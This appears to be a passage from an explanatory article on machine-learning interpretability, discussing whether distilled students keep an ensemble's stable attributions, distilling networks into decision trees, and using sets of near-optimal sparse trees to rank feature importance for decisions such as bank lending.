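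In a speech-recognition experiment, Hinton and colleagues distilled ten networks into one. The single network kept more than 80% of the ensemble's improvement in classifying short frames of sound. The ensemble's improvement in recognising words was smaller, but the single network kept that too. They tried temperatures of 1, 2, 5 and 10 to get the best result, with a relative weight of 0.5 on the true labels.

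Distillation has kept less of the improvement in other setups. Hinton and colleagues mention a study that used a large unlabelled dataset to distill a large speech model into a small one at a temperature of 1. Its best student closed only 28% of the gap in error rate between the two models. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, because the student here had to replace a single larger network rather than ten networks of the same design.

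### Does the student keep the stable explanations?

A student distilled from an ensemble takes little compute to run and has only one set of internal parts to study. But a bank that built an ensemble to get stable explanations mainly needs to know whether students of two separate ensembles would explain the same decision in the same way. To test this, researchers could train several ensembles with no members in common, distil each into a student with a new seed, and compare the students' attributions with those of the ensembles and of ordinary single networks. In 2023, Ley and colleagues left the effect of distillation on consistency to future work, and a direct test is hard to find.

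Some of the ensemble's stability may survive distillation. A student that matched its teacher's output on every possible input would also have the same gradients. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, averaging distilled networks improved accuracy much less than averaging ordinary ones. This suggests that the distilled networks had more features in common, so their attributions may be more alike too.

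*What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) found that students can inherit many properties of a teacher just by copying its outputs. For example, a student that would otherwise be fair can pick up the biases of an unfair teacher. But it also cites a study in which students agreed with their teachers on test images not much more often than independently trained networks did.

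In practice, the student matches its teacher only approximately and only on the training inputs, which does little to constrain its gradients. Suppose the student's output differs from the teacher's by $0.01\sin(100x)$, where $x$ is one of the features. The difference never exceeds 0.01, but its slope can be as large as 1. The student could therefore make nearly the same predictions as the teacher but have very different saliency.

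Duplicate features are a second obstacle. If a dataset contains the same income in two columns, a large ensemble gives both columns about equal credit on average. But the columns are identical in every example the student trains on, so the student can't learn from the ensemble's predictions how to divide the credit. The division depends on the student's random starting weights, as it does for any single network.

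A student may also use only some of the features its teacher uses. In *On Explaining Knowledge Distillation*, Adhane, Dehshibi and colleagues (2024) use heat maps to compare the features students learn from their teachers with those they ignore. They report that the learned features centre on important textures and parts of objects, while the ignored ones are irrelevant to the task. Dropping irrelevant features may improve the student, but its explanations may then differ from the teacher's.

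One remedy is to train the student on explanations as well as predictions. *Good Teachers Explain* (2024) does this by rewarding similarity between the student's explanations and the teacher's. In one experiment, the teacher was a convolutional network and the student was a vision transformer, an image network without convolutions. The student's explanations developed patterns similar to the teacher's, and when the image shifted, they largely shifted with it. This method could be extended to use an ensemble's averaged attribution as the target. A student that closely imitated that target should have more stable explanations, but researchers would still need to check that its predictions depend on the features its explanations credit.

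### Distilling into a decision tree

Distilling an ensemble into a decision tree could also restore the first sense of interpretability. *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (Frosst and Hinton, 2017) used a trained network to create a tree that gives each branch a probability instead of a yes-or-no answer. This tree did better on new data than a similar tree trained directly on the data, but that comparison doesn't measure how much of the network's accuracy it kept.

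Finding a good tree is also a hard computational problem. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) proves that a program can convert a network into a tree in polynomial time under a strong assumption about the network's internal activations. For every path that starts at the tree's root, some weighted sum of those activations must show whether an input follows that path. Whether trained networks meet this condition is an empirical question.

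A distilled tree's explanations are exact only if the tree makes the decisions. If a bank keeps using its ensemble but explains each decision with a tree that agrees with the ensemble on 95% of applicants, one applicant in 20 gets an explanation for a decision the bank didn't make. Even when the two agree, the ensemble may have used different features.

### Starting with a simple model

If the goal is a model that people can follow, it may be better to build one from the start, as Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019). *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) cites her article for the finding that the loss of accuracy may be negligible in some applications. Her argument is strongest for tables whose columns are meaningful on their own. A short decision tree can make good use of whether a person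 has more than three earlier offences, but the brightness of a single pixel is little help in telling whether a picture shows a cat.

A simple model that is as accurate as the ensemble avoids most of the problems above. A single decision tree takes little compute to run, and the path an input follows through it exactly explains the decision. If a program finds the best possible tree for the data, the result also doesn't depend on the random seed. But many other trees may be almost as good, and they may rely on different features.

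Arslan and colleagues developed a program, SORTD, that lists such trees in order of quality, starting with the best. It minimises

$$\text{error rate} + \lambda \times \text{number of leaves}$$

so with λ = 0.01, an extra leaf is worthwhile only if it corrects more than 1% of the examples. The researchers measured a feature's importance by how much worse the trees became when they removed the feature. They then compared the importance ranking from the single best tree with the ranking from the best 10,000 trees, and did the same for the best 100. They used 29 datasets, 20 resamples of each, and trees with at most four levels of questions.

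The next table shows six of the datasets. Kendall's τ is the share of feature pairs that appear in the same order in two rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders, so it is 1 for identical rankings.

| Dataset | Features | τ, best tree | τ, best 100 | Top-5 overlap, best tree | Top-5 overlap, best 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 11 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Compas (reoffending) | 12 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
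| FICO (home-equity loans) | 17 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Bank (marketing) | 23 | −0.22 | 0.64 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Hepatitis | 34 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| HTRU2 (pulsars) | 57 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The ranking from the best tree had a τ of at least 0.7 on five of the 29 datasets, compared with 17 for the ranking from the best 100 trees. The top five features overlapped by at least 0.8 on 19 datasets for the best tree and on 26 for the best 100.

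Arslan and colleagues describe the overlap as a Jaccard index, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. Two lists of five features have an index of 4/6, or 0.67, if they share four features and 1 if they share all five, so a value of 0.8 is impossible. All the published values are multiples of 0.2, which suggests that they are the share of the five features in common. If so, an overlap of 0.8 means one of the five features differs.

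Some of the low τ values for single trees probably come from ties. A tree with four levels of questions can test at most 15 features, and removing a feature it doesn't use can't make it worse. So on HTRU2, at least 42 of the 57 features have zero importance for the best tree. In such a case, τ may be low because most features are tied at zero, rather than because the tree ranks features differently from the larger set. Ties affect the top-five overlaps less, and these still show clear differences on Compas, FICO and Bank.

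The 10,000 reference trees aren't always close to the best one. With the same λ and depth, finding that many trees meant accepting an objective up to 5% above the best on a tic-tac-toe dataset, 23% on Bank and 39% on a thyroid dataset. Some of the difference in importance may therefore come from including worse trees.

The experiment compares larger and smaller sets of trees for the same data, so it doesn't measure stability under retraining. But it shows that many good trees can describe the data differently from the best one, and a small change in the data could make one of them the best. Edelhertz and colleagues' resampling results, described earlier, are more direct evidence that a single tree's predictions are unstable.

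A bank could use one tree for its decisions and report average feature importance over the best 100 trees. The tree's path would explain each decision, and the average would show which features matter in good trees generally. The bank could also choose a tree for reasons other than accuracy. On the Compas dataset, Arslan and colleagues found that giving up 0.5% in accuracy could reduce the gap in true-positive rates between two groups from 7% to 2.5%.

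### Evidence about users

Ley and colleagues argue that contradictory explanations can confuse users and erode their trust, but their experiments compare attributions, not people's reactions. Higher agreement scores therefore don't show that applicants understand a decision better. Arslan and colleagues rely on a finding closer to actual use, that a decision tree's size is related to how easily people understand it.

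A useful experiment would show one group of applicants only the averaged attribution and another group both the average and the spread across networks. Researchers could then ask both groups which change to the application would reverse the decision, and check their answers against the ensemble's decisions on the changed applications. They should also measure trust separately from correct answers, because a stable explanation could make people more confident without helping them understand the model.
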